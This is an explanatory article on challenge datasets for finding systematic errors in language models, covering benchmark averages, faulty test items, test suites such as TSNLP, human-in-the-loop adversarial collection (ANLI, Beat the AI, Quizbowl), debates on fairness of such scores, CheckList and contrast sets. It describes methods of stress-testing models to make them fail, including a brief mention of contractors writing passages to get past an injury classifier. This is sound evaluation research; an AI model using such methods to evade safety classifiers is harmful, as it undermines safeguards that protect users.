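# Finding systematic errors and "bad apple" inputs in language models with interactive challenge datasets

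## What challenge datasets and failure modes are

A challenge dataset is a set of test questions that people or programs have written or selected to expose particular weaknesses in a language model. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to an input. A failure mode is a recurring pattern of errors with a shared cause. Researchers build challenge datasets largely to find failure modes, because ordinary tests are poor at revealing them.

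Language models are ordinarily tested with a benchmark, which is a set of test items that each pair an input with the answer or behaviour the tester expects. The tester runs the model being tested (the target model) on hundreds or thousands of items, marks each output right or wrong, and reports the share it got right as its accuracy. Belinkov and Glass (2018) note in their survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* that most benchmarks for language software take their items from existing bodies of text. Common constructions therefore appear often and rare ones hardly at all, so the score describes the average case. A challenge dataset is deliberately less representative of ordinary use.

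### What an average leaves out

Suppose two models each get 100 items wrong on a benchmark of 1,000 items, divided by subject into ten equal groups. Both score 90%. Model A makes 10 errors in every group, while Model B makes 82 errors in one group, say questions about dates, and 2 in each of the other nine. B is better on nine of the ten subjects, with 98% right against A's 90%, but it gets only 18% of the date questions right.

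The better model for a user depends on how often they ask about dates. If dates make up a share *p* of their questions, B's expected error rate is 0.82*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*) = 0.02 + 0.80*p*, while A's stays at 0.10. The two rates are equal at *p* = 0.10, which is also the share of date questions in the benchmark. B would fail on 42% of questions for a booking service where half the questions involve dates, but on 2% for a user who never mentions a date.

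The obvious remedy is to report a separate score for each group. Such a group is called a slice, meaning a subset of test items that share a describable property. Slices help only if someone has thought of the right property. If the benchmark's author had grouped the items by length instead of subject, B's date errors might well have spread over all ten groups, and the two models would have looked alike again. Rare weaknesses are even harder to detect. If only 5 of the 1,000 items test a weakness, a model that fails all five loses just half a percentage point overall.

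This matters more once the leading models have nearly equal scores. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models on each with the gap expected from chance variation. By their index, 29 of the 60 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the benchmark could no longer reliably separate the top models. That count depends on a rather generous allowance for chance, because they treat a test of *n* items as though it had only √*n*. On a 1,000-item test with scores near 90%, the best and fifth-best models could be about 4.5 points apart and the benchmark would still count as highly saturated. When they varied this allowance, the benchmarks kept much the same order, but fewer than a quarter stayed in the same saturation band, so the figure of 29 is uncertain. Their advice to report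 results by subgroup of items doesn't depend on that figure, since a single accuracy score can hide differences between subskills even on an unsaturated benchmark.

An average also combines different kinds of error. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) separates whether a response reached a final answer from whether that answer was right. When responses to problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark, were limited to 2,048 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), 49 of 450 from Qwen models and 5 of 300 from DeepSeek models ended without a final answer. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, none of the 300 DeepSeek responses was cut off. A tester who saw only the accuracy score would have attributed the responses cut off at 2,048 tokens to mathematical errors.

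### From single errors to patterns

*PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automatically searches for inputs a model gets wrong, and it formally defines what counts as a failure. For an input *x*, the target model's output is *f*(*x*) and the reference answer is *y*\*(*x*). A verifier *V* compares the two and returns 1 if it accepts the output as correct and 0 if it doesn't. A failure case is any *x* for which *V* returns 0. The verifier is one form of judge, evaluators' broader term for the person or model that decides whether an output is a failure, usually by a written rubric.

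Under this formula, a failure case can result from a wrong reference answer or a judging error, as well as from a wrong output by the target model.

A failure mode, in the same scheme, is a subset of the failure cases that share an error mechanism or an underlying cause. Huang and colleagues insist that the grouping should reflect how the model fails and not merely what the input is about, so model B's 82 date errors are not yet a failure mode. Perhaps 50 of them come from forgetting leap years and 32 from reading 03/04 as 4 March when 3 April was intended. The two errors have different mechanisms and most likely need different repairs. The leap-year error might also occur outside the dates group, such as in a question about daily interest on a loan. The definition sets no minimum size and doesn't specify how alike two errors must be to count as one mechanism, so someone has to judge that.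 Huang and colleagues warn that a cluster of similar-looking failures can mix several mechanisms.

### Three meanings of "bad apple"

People sometimes call a single example a bad apple when it seems to account for unusually poor behaviour or an unusually poor score. This informal term has no standard definition and can mean three quite different things.

A "bad apple" may mean an input that the target model gets wrong even though the question is clear and the reference answer is correct.

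A "bad apple" may mean a faulty test item. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* sorts these into ambiguous questions, incorrect answer keys and grading problems, such as a grader that rejects "4.00" where the key has "4". A faulty item can even look like a systematic weakness in the model. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), one rating procedure found a certain kind of reasoning failure in 83.9% of a set of Bengali responses, while human raters found it in 12.9%. That could have looked like a model struggling with Bengali, but the Bengali material came from at most two problems. The wording of one had apparently lost the detail that a character's 702 puppies were spotted, so the model counted none of them as spotted.

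A "bad apple" may also be a training example that taught the model its error. *Explaining undesirable model behavior*, a post by researchers at the Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, uses the term for documents in a training collection of trillions of tokens that lead to undesirable output. Estimating which training examples caused a given behaviour is called data attribution, and it can lead directly to a fix. In *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues identify the training examples that drive a classifier's failures on minority groups and remove them, discarding only a small part of the data.

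A developer who confuses these meanings may mistake a faulty test item for a real failure and train the model to give a wrong answer.

### Test suites, their decline and their return

Purpose-made tests for language software date back to at least 1987, when Hewlett-Packard Laboratories distributed a well-known English test suite. Balkan, Arnold and Meijer (1994), in *Test Suites for Natural Language Processing*, describe a test suite as a list of specially constructed sentences and compare it with a test corpus, a body of naturally occurring text. They regarded the two as complementary. Developers need controlled examples to locate a system's deficiencies, while buyers need text like their own documents to find out whether a product will cope with them.

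The largest effort of the period was TSNLP, which the European Commission funded from December 1993 to March 1996. Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues report in *TSNLP* about 5,000 test items for each of English, French and German, compared with 3,000 in the Hewlett-Packard suite. They kept sentences short and vocabulary small so that each item would isolate one grammatical phenomenon. They also made ungrammatical items by slightly changing grammatical ones, for example turning "He saw the boy" into "He the boy saw", because testing a grammar checker only on correct text would not reveal that it accepts both sentences.

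The French aerospace firm Aerospatiale, a partner in the TSNLP project, tried the project's test items on a commercial French grammar checker. The checker did well on agreement, such as matching a verb to its subject, and badly on complementation, the rules for what may or must follow a given verb or adjective. *Framework and Resources for Natural Language Parser Evaluation* (2007) describes how TSNLP users record results by class of phenomenon, with separate figures for grammatical and ungrammatical items. Aerospatiale could therefore see which part of the grammar was at fault, whereas one overall score would have shown only that the product was mediocre. A German team linked the suite to its own parser and could see after an overnight run how each change had affected the system.

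Balkan and colleagues acknowledged the limits of test suites. Critics could fairly object that some of the phenomena in them never occur in real life. The method also suited grammar better than meaning, and it worked best when a tester could specify the right output in advance. Nobody can do that for translation, because a sentence has many good translations.

The practice then faded for what Belinkov and Glass call "a hiatus of a couple of decades". In a footnote, they speculate that large-scale quantitative evaluation of statistical systems displaced it. Neural networks brought it back. Older systems used human-readable features, such as word classes or grammatical categories, but a neural network has no such list to inspect, so testers probed its behaviour instead. The newer challenge sets tend to concentrate on a few phenomena, while the old suites aimed at completeness. Hand-built sets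 typically hold hundreds of items, and automatically built ones hold from several thousand to more than a million.

Challenge datasets have also proved useful in practice. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave a structured method of writing tests to the team responsible for a commercial model that classifies text as positive or negative. The team had already tested the model extensively, but still found new bugs that it could act on. This is evidence from only one team and one model, although the team had every reason to know its own product's faults. Belinkov and Glass point out that whether a system should be expected to do well on specially chosen hard cases depends on the purpose, and they suggest judging a low score against human performance on the same items.

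### What interaction adds

A fixed test is complete before the target model answers any item, whereas in an interactive test each answer guides the next question. Researchers say there is a "model in the loop" when people or programs write or select items in response to a live model's answers.

Suppose a tester asks how many days it is from 28 February to 2 March 2024, and the model answers "two". The right answer is three, because 2024 was a leap year. A fixed test would only record the error. An interactive tester can ask the same question about 2023, and then ask how many days it is from 30 April to 2 May. If the model gets both right, month boundaries are not the problem, but leap years might be. After only a few questions, the tester has a hypothesis about a failure mode and can check it with 2028, and then with 1900, which was not a leap year. Interactive testing helps most with rare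 failures. If a weakness affects one input in a thousand, a tester who draws questions at random needs a thousand of them on average to find it once, and would learn little more from the next few hundred.

Huang and colleagues express the same idea as a policy, a rule that uses the inputs tried so far, and whether the model failed on each, to produce the next input. A person with a hunch follows such a policy informally, and a search program implements one in code.

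A drawback of interactive datasets is that their items reflect only the search that produced them. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B failed 86% of the time on questions that ProbeLLM generated from a starting set of items from MMLU, a standard exam-style benchmark. That figure measures how good ProbeLLM was at finding errors, not how often a user would encounter one.

### From finding a failure to repairing it

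After an interactive search finds a wrong answer, improving the model takes seven steps. The leap-year example can illustrate all of them.

1. Find an input on which the target model appears to fail, such as the question about 28 February 2024.
2. Verify that the failure is real. The reference answer has to be right, the question has to have one reading, and the model has to fail on it more than once, since many models choose their words partly at random.
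3. Group the failure with others that seem to share its mechanism.
4. Locate the trigger, the feature of the input whose presence causes the failure and whose removal stops it. Changing only the year would show whether the leap year is what matters.
5. Trace the cause in the training data, perhaps to a batch of worked examples that treat every February as having 28 days.
6. Estimate how often the failure occurs in ordinary use, which requires a sample that nobody picked for its difficulty.
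7. Repair the model and retest it, on new leap-year questions as well as the old ones, and on unrelated tasks that the repair might have harmed.

Few projects go through all seven steps. Outsiders most often have to skip tracing the cause because, as *Explaining undesirable model behavior* points out, the developers of most open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) don't release the training data. The steps can also feed into one another out of order. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) proposes, as future work, that annotators build challenge sets interactively, specifically to identify problematic training data, which would connect the start of the cycle to its fifth step.

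There is some direct evidence that training on known failures can help repair a model. Huang and colleagues trained two models on failures that their program had found. Both improved on sets of error-prone questions, and their scores on ordinary benchmarks held steady. The gains grew up to about 150 to 200 training examples, then declined slightly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the decline may come from too many near-identical failures pulling the model toward narrow patterns. A developer who has collected a thousand examples of one failure mode may therefore do better to train on a fraction of them and use the remaining effort to look for a different failure mode.

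## People writing questions against a live model

A common way to put a model in the loop is to pay people to write items that the model gets wrong, while they watch its answers. The best-known example uses natural language inference, a task in which the model receives a short passage (the context) and a statement about it (the hypothesis). The model labels the hypothesis an entailment if the context shows it is true, a contradiction if the context shows it is false, and neutral if the context shows neither. If the context is "Anna sold her only car on Friday", then "Anna owned a car on Thursday" is an entailment, "Anna has never owned a car" is a contradiction, and "Anna bought a bicycle" is neutral.

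By 2019 the leading models scored above 90% on SNLI, a large collection of such items written by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Some of that success came from clues in the wording. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, trained a language model called RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone, without the texts, and it still chose the right label for about 71% of SNLI items. The right label depends on whether the hypothesis follows from the text, so the wording of the hypotheses must have given clues to the labels. Contradictions, for instance, may contain more negative words. Crowdworkers can't notice this when they write without a model, but if they see a model's answer, they at least learn that the item was easy.

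### How a writer produces one item

Nie and colleagues built their dataset, usually shortened to ANLI, with the following procedure.

1. A writer receives a context and a target label, such as contradiction.
2. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the label but that the model might get wrong.
3. The model classifies it immediately, and the writer sees the probability it assigned to each label.
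4. If the model chose the target label, the writer tries again, up to five times in the first round of collection and ten times in later rounds. If it chose another label, the writer stops and explains why the model might have failed.
5. Two other people check the label, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree. The researchers discard the item if the writer and the verifiers still can't agree.

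The context in one example described melee weapons as used for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The writer had to produce a contradiction and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat". The model labelled this an entailment, perhaps because the sentence repeats so much of the context. Two verifiers labelled it a contradiction and one labelled it neutral, so the item stayed in the dataset.

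Writers earned a bonus for each failure the verifiers confirmed. Without verification, they could have earned it most easily by writing something ambiguous or attaching the wrong label. Nie and colleagues put only confirmed failures into the test sets and added the hypotheses that the model had classified correctly to the training data. They then trained a new model on everything collected so far and gave it to the writers for the next round.

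### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The writers first faced BERT, a 2018 model that Nie and colleagues had trained on SNLI and a similar collection, MultiNLI. In the second and third rounds they faced RoBERTa, a stronger model. Nie and colleagues trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that writers wouldn't learn the quirks of a single network.

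| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | BERT | RoBERTa, several copies | RoBERTa, several copies, with round 2 data added |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test items | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Hypotheses on which model and writer disagreed | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
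| Disagreements that verifiers confirmed as model errors, as a share of all hypotheses | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per context | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The confirmed error rate fell by more than half after the first round. It rose slightly in the third, when the contexts became more varied, but on Wikipedia contexts alone it fell again, to 6.9%. Nie and colleagues treat this rate as a measure of the model's quality, provided that the writers stay equally skilled and the contexts equally difficult. Writers had up to five tries per context in the first round and ten in later rounds. When a writer never fooled the model, the higher limit allowed more unsuccessful attempts to be added to the count, which may explain part of the fall.

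The table also shows why verification matters. If verifiers checked every disagreement, as the procedure requires, they confirmed about 62% of the apparent failures in the first round and only about half in each of the other two. Without this step, a tester would have reported roughly twice as many errors in round 2 as the verifiers confirmed. A linguist who annotated 500 of the confirmed items from each round found an ambiguous text or a debatable label in only 3% to 4% of them.

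The same annotation recorded what kind of inference each item required. Reasoning about numbers, mostly dates and ages, appeared in 38% of first-round items but in less than half that share by the third round, while items that depended on particular word meanings became more common. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) predicts that writers will explore widely at first and then settle on the kinds of reasoning hardest for the current model. Such a round therefore gives a rough list of candidate failure modes for one model, but it doesn't show how often each occurs in ordinary text.

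Guessing would score 33% on these tests. BERT scored 0% on the first-round test, which contains only items that BERT got wrong. The RoBERTa models used in rounds 2 and 3 scored 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds' tests. These scores are above zero because an item qualified if just one of the copies got it wrong. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 73.8%, 48.9% and 44.4% on the three tests, and its SNLI score stayed at 92.6%.

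The gains in rounds 2 and 3 are less impressive than they look. A RoBERTa model trained on the same data but shown only the hypotheses scored 46.3% and 42.8%, so reading the context added less than three points. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the tests were extremely hard, and they rule out bad training data by showing that RoBERTa learned ordinary inference well from ANLI alone. But the hypothesis-only model also scored clearly above the 33% or so expected by chance because, as Nie and colleagues acknowledge, the wording of some hypotheses still gave away the answer.

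All these scores are now out of date. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested newer models trained only on ordinary inference data. About half of them still scored at chance on round 1, and only the largest versions of a model called DeBERTa clearly beat chance on rounds 2 and 3. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots of 2026, so the results don't set an upper limit on what current models can do. Nie and colleagues planned from the start to collect another round against a stronger model if models mastered the dataset.

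### What other designs change

*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) summarises an earlier contest, *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, in which some teams built language systems and others tried to break them. The breakers made small edits to existing sentences to try to make a system get the new version wrong. Unlike ANLI's writers, they had no live model to consult, so they had to predict where a system would fail from what they knew about language. This suits linguists better than crowdworkers.

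Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, gave writers much more information about the model. The writers composed questions for Quizbowl, a trivia contest in which each question moves from obscure clues to easy ones and players can interrupt as soon as they know the answer. As a writer typed, the screen showed the model's five best guesses and the point in the question at which its top guess first became correct. It also highlighted the words that had most influenced the guess.

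For their neural network, they estimated the influence of word *i* as (∂*f*/∂**v**ᵢ) · **v**ᵢ, where *f* is the model's output for its predicted answer and **v**ᵢ is the list of numbers the model uses to represent the word. This approximates how much the output would drop if the word were removed, without rerunning the model for every word.

In one example, a writer wants the answer "Johannes Brahms" and begins with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The model immediately answers correctly. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears on Brahms's Wikipedia page, so they change the clue to call him only "the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein", and the model guesses Chopin. The model recovers when a later clue mentions "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", so the writer gives the title in German instead. After these few edits, the writer can reasonably hypothesize that the model fails because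 it relies on matching distinctive phrases.

The writers were trivia enthusiasts, and the researchers awarded prizes for questions read aloud at live matches between people and computers. Writers could submit a question even if the model had answered it, which reduced the temptation to write unfair questions. The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. In a trial with 60 of these and 60 ordinary championship questions, human players correctly answered 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also buzzed in earlier on the new questions, which were therefore no harder for people, although they were harder for machines.

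Reading comprehension needs a different rule for when the model has failed, because the answer is a phrase, not a label. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write a question about a passage and highlight the answer in it. The model then selected its own phrase, and a program compared the two using F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). Here *P* is the share of the model's words that appear in the human answer, and *R* is the share of the human's words that appear in the model's. If the human highlights "New York" and the model selects "New York City", *P* is 2/3, *R* is 1 and F1 is 0.8. Any score above 0.4 counted as a win for the model, so writers couldn't earn credit for a trivial difference in wording.

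Bartolo and colleagues ran this procedure separately against three models of increasing strength: BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. They collected 12,000 questions with each and paid $2.00 for a task of up to five questions. Writers beat BiDAF on 59.4% of attempts and RoBERTa on 44.0%. The questions written against RoBERTa were also harder for people, whose F1 was 73.7 on them and 78.5 on those written against BiDAF. The BiDAF questions soon became less challenging for models. RoBERTa, once trained on suitable data, scored 73.2 on them, not far below the human score.

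Dynabench turned this kind of collection into a standing online platform where a broad population of annotators tries to make a reference model fail. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) report the objections to fixed benchmarks in Dynabench's documentation: models soon reach top scores, the items contain clues that give away the answers, researchers tune their systems to the benchmarks, and high scores can mislead. Several later studies used Dynabench's software for their experiments. Other projects have changed who writes the items or how the failures are used. In AdaTest, for example, a language model drafts items for a person to choose from, and Redwood Research had contractors write passages to get past a classifier for descriptions of injury.

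The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that opened in 2022, offered prizes for datasets on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Entrants had to show a trend across models of several sizes, so a chance mistake by one model was not enough to win. This requirement favors errors that models make more often as they grow, such as completing a famous quotation from memory when the instructions ask for a different ending. However, when Google researchers tested a still larger model on the winning datasets, performance on several of them rose again.

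Some recent datasets also aim to defeat models but don't use the full loop. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a set of questions about real audio recordings, designed to be easy for people and hard for current models, and calls it adversarial. But people wrote these questions before the research began and for other purposes, so the questions avoid some of the habits crowdworkers fall into when they write for a benchmark. No writer revised a question in response to a model's answer either, which makes the dataset closer to a fixed challenge set than to ANLI.

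### Whether the scores are fair

Every item in ANLI's test sets is there because a particular model got it wrong. Bowman and Dahl argue that this makes the scores a poor guide to which model is better.

Suppose three models answer the same 1,000 questions. Models P and Q each get 100 wrong, including 40 that both miss. Model R gets 200 wrong, but only 20 of those are questions P also missed. On the full test, P and Q score 90% and R scores 80%. If a researcher builds a benchmark from P's 100 failures, P scores 0%, Q scores 60%, and R comes first with 80% despite being the worst of the three on the full test. R's other 180 errors don't count because P answered those questions correctly, so they aren't in the benchmark. A developer could therefore climb the rankings with a model that makes different errors from P, even if it makes no fewer errors overall.

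Bowman and Dahl add that this kind of selection removes whatever the model in the loop already does well, so the benchmark stops covering the whole task. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a question-writing experiment that shows this. Of 1,130 questions that people wrote without a model, 148 began with "when", compared with only 50 of 1,130 questions that BERT answered incorrectly. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers had little reason to ask about them.

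*Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, a 2022 talk by Bowman, extends the objection from rankings to the scores themselves. A model that makes any errors at all will score zero on a test made only from those errors. A competent reader would also score zero on a test made only from questions that reader got wrong or judged differently from the majority. Nobody would conclude that the reader can't read, and Bowman argues that a low score on such a test doesn't measure a model's overall competence either. He worries that critics will cite these scores as proof that language models don't work, and that companies whose systems plainly do work will then ignore researchers' other warnings.

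The datasets' own results are evidence for the objection. On ANLI's second-round test, the RoBERTa models that writers had tried to fool scored 19.3%, while a BERT model that had also trained on the first round's data scored 32.6%, even though RoBERTa was more than four points better than BERT on MultiNLI. Bartolo and colleagues measured the effect more directly by retraining the same models on the same data with different random starting points. The retrained BERT answered 19.7% of the questions exactly right, where the original had scored 0%. Its ability hadn't changed, so roughly a fifth of the original failures were specific to one trained copy of the model.

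Phang and colleagues, Bowman among them, tried to test the problem at a larger scale. Because human writing is expensive, they mostly used AFLite, a program that filters an existing dataset. It trains many simple classifiers on a model's internal representations of random portions of the data, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats until few easy items remain. Phang and colleagues applied it to four datasets with each of 18 models. The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model, but the ranking changed with the choice of filtering model. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers filtered the test with the same base model, and none rose. Stronger filters also kept more of the items on which the original human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models depended on the most contentious labels.

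AFLite is an imperfect analogy for people writing questions, because it can only discard existing questions, whereas a person can invent a new kind. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same bias in ANLI and in the *Beat the AI* datasets, but they tested only two of the models that writers had faced, and they decline to draw strong conclusions. They also found that the human-written tests were harder for all the models, though stronger models generally still did better.

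The Quizbowl results are also mixed. Questions written to fool a search-based system also reduced the accuracy of a neural network that no writer had targeted, from 54.1% to 32.4%. A leading system that had beaten expert players 475–200 on ordinary questions lost 300–30 to a comparable human team on these. But questions written to fool a different neural network barely affected the search-based system. Only testing on other models can show whether a question exposes a weakness that many models share or one specific to a single design.

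### Whether the items make good training data

If the failures were only quirks of the model people wrote against, other models should learn little from them. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning crowdworkers to write questions against BERT, against another model, ELECTRA, or with no model. All three groups used the same passages and earned the same base pay of $0.75 for five questions. Workers facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each source.

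Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions. In *Beat the AI*, RoBERTa answered 21.9% of the questions written against it exactly right after training on questions that BERT had gotten wrong, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On 12 datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. It gave BERT significantly higher scores on nine of the 12, by more than 10 percentage points on six. One exception was DROP, where training on adversarial questions often helped. DROP was also built with a model in the loop.

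Kaushik and colleagues also compared questions the model got wrong with a random sample of all the questions the same workers wrote, including those it answered correctly. The random sample usually made better training data, so a developer who discards the questions the model answered correctly is probably losing useful material. Adding the adversarial questions to a larger ordinary dataset, instead of using them alone, reduced the disadvantage but gave no clear general benefit.

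That experiment ran for a single round against fixed models. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) tested whether more rounds would change the result. Crowdworkers wrote 550 hypotheses a day for 20 rounds, all about the same ten passages. One group wrote without a model, another wrote against a fixed model, and a third wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round. To judge the results, the researchers and invited experts wrote 1,000 separate test items without a model.

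For the first four rounds, the ordinary data produced the most accurate model. Then its gains levelled off, and data from the group facing the retrained model overtook it. By round 20, that group's data gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the ordinary data. Human accuracy was 93.2%. The data also helped a different model, ALBERT, which reached 85.8% with data from the retrained loop and 83.1% with the ordinary data. Each adversarial item cost about twice as much to collect, so a project with money for only a few rounds would have done better collecting ordinary data.

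The disagreement with Kaushik and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because the 20-round test items were about the same ten passages as the training data. When Wallace, Williams and colleagues tested their final models on two inference datasets about other texts, models trained on each of the three kinds of data performed about equally well. Collecting data over many rounds can cover a narrow subject more thoroughly, but neither experiment showed that adversarial data makes a model more reliable in general.

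Good training data can still make an unfair test. The researchers who ran the 20-round experiment favour adversarial collection for training, but they measured progress on items that nobody had selected against a model. Bowman agrees that the method is promising for training, and also for analysing a model's behaviour and comparing the robustness of a known set of models. He and Dahl also see a place for contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in each of several systems. Such a contest avoids the problem with P, Q and R because every system faces its own attackers.

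Bowman recommends using the loop only to discover what a fair benchmark should test. If writers keep defeating a model with negation, for example, the next step is to hire careful workers to collect a representative sample of sentences with negation, including those the model handles well, and to check the labels thoroughly. Bowman admits that this is slower but thinks it is feasible. Models pretrained on large amounts of text no longer need a large training set for each benchmark, and small test sets are safer than they were because tuning a model's training settings now matters much less. Phang and colleagues advise anyone who reports scores on the adversarial items themselves to test a wide range of models and not to judge how hard the items are by the model used to select them.

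## Controlled variants and tests of expected behaviour

People who write test items against a live model find failures one at a time, and a single failure rarely shows what went wrong. A tester who already suspects a weakness can instead state a rule for how the model should behave, then make many items that test the rule but are otherwise easy. For example, to test whether a model overlooks the word "not", they need plain sentences that differ mainly in whether and how they use it.

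### Stating what the model should do

CheckList, which Ribeiro and colleagues gave to the team behind a commercial sentiment model, organises such tests in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names, typing errors or the order of events, and the columns are three types of test. Google's sentiment model, which labels text as positive, negative or neutral, failed tests of all three types in late 2019.

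- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple items with known answers. "I didn't love the food" should come out negative. Google's model got 76.4% of such sentences wrong.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter and requires the output to stay the same. When the testers swapped one place name for another in tweets to airlines, Google's prediction changed 20.8% of the time. They counted a change only if the label switched and its probability moved by more than 0.1.
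- A directional expectation test makes a change that should push the output a known way, or at least not the opposite way. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet shouldn't make it more positive, but Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

Invariance tests and many directional tests need no answer key, because they compare two outputs from the same model. A tester can therefore run them on thousands of unlabelled tweets. However, a model that called every tweet neutral would pass both examples above, so testers still need the simple items with known answers.

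Testers usually write a template, such as "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}", and a list of words for each gap, rather than writing every item by hand. A program then produces every combination, so five negations, six verbs and 20 nouns give 600 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the lists. Variety matters because a model may handle "didn't" but fail on "can't say I", which a tester with only a handful of sentences could easily miss.

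Templates can also reveal a weakness that an ordinary slice would hide. A RoBERTa sentiment model correctly labelled 93.9% of the items containing negation in SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, and BERT correctly labelled 91.5%. But RoBERTa failed on 30.2% of template sentences like "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", and BERT failed on 74.0%. Reviewers probably signal their verdict in several ways, so a model can often get the label right without handling the negation correctly.

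A template also lets the tester swap two words and hold everything else fixed. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT reading-comprehension model texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who was a doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. With "secretary" in place of "doctor", the imbalance reversed, and the model wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of cases and the woman in 60.5%. A tester who had used only male doctors would have concluded that the model handled this kind of negation well.

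### Small edits that change the right answer

Invariance tests detect when a model reacts to things it should ignore. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to test for the opposite fault, ignoring things that matter. An expert takes an item, called the pivot, from an existing test set and makes a few small edits that usually change the right answer.

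One pivot pairs two photographs with a statement that two similarly-colored and similarly-posed dogs are face to face in one image. The statement is true, but changing "two" to "three", "dogs" to "cats" or "similarly-colored" to "differently-colored" makes it false. Most of the wording stays the same, so a model that relied on some clue in the original wording will wrongly give the old answer. Such clues are common. In DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset about numbers, the most frequent answer to "How many...?" questions is 2.

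The formal definition of a contrast set starts from a distance *d*(*x*, *x*′) between two inputs. For a pivot *x* and a small distance ε, the local decision boundary is the set of all pairs (*x*′, *y*′) with *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε, where *y*′ is the correct answer to *x*′. A contrast set *C*(*x*) is any sample from that set. A model is consistent on *C*(*x*) if its prediction equals *y*′ for every item, so one mistake makes it inconsistent on the whole contrast set. Nobody has a satisfactory formula for *d* for natural-language inputs, so Gardner and colleagues rely on experts to judge whether an edit is small.

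Consistency counts a contrast set as correct only if the model gets every item in it right, so the score depends on how errors are distributed. Suppose a tester has 50 contrast sets of four items each and a model gets 20 of the 200 items wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. Its consistency is also 90% (45 of 50 sets) if the errors fill five sets, but only 60% (30 of 50) if each error is in a different set. Larger sets also make at least one error per set more likely, so consistency scores from datasets with different set sizes aren't directly comparable.

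Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets. Models did worse on them than on the original tests, by up to 25%. For many of the datasets, one person could produce roughly 1,000 items in about a week, though the effort varied a lot. The experts worked without a model in the loop, to avoid the bias toward one model's quirks that affects Adversarial NLI. But Gardner and colleagues accept trying a model on the first few edits to see which phenomena are worth the time.

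A poor score on a contrast set shows that a model handles some inputs near the pivot badly, but a perfect score is much weaker evidence that it handles them all well, because the expert has tried only a few of the possible edits. The same is true of CheckList. The commercial sentiment models correctly labelled sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, and Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the models weren't unfair enough to fail such a simple test.

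### Items that defeat a shortcut

A hypothesis about a model's errors can name the wrong rule that the model follows, which is more specific than "the model is bad at negation". McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models for natural language inference assume a text entails any sentence whose words all appear in it. This rule gives the right answer for "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge". But a model that follows it will also say that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails "The actor paid the judge", which is wrong.

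They had good reason to suspect it, because in MultiNLI, which many such models are trained on, 2,158 items with complete word overlap supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. About half of the 261 had a negation in the text but not in the hypothesis, so a model could classify these correctly by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

Their dataset, HANS, tests for this rule and two narrower versions of it. The first is that a text entails any unbroken run of its words, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would entail "The actor danced". The second is that a text entails any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would entail "The artist slept". For each of the three rules, they wrote five templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 sentence pairs from each template.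 Both kinds are needed because a model that never answered "entailment" would score 100% if the rule gave the wrong answer on every item.

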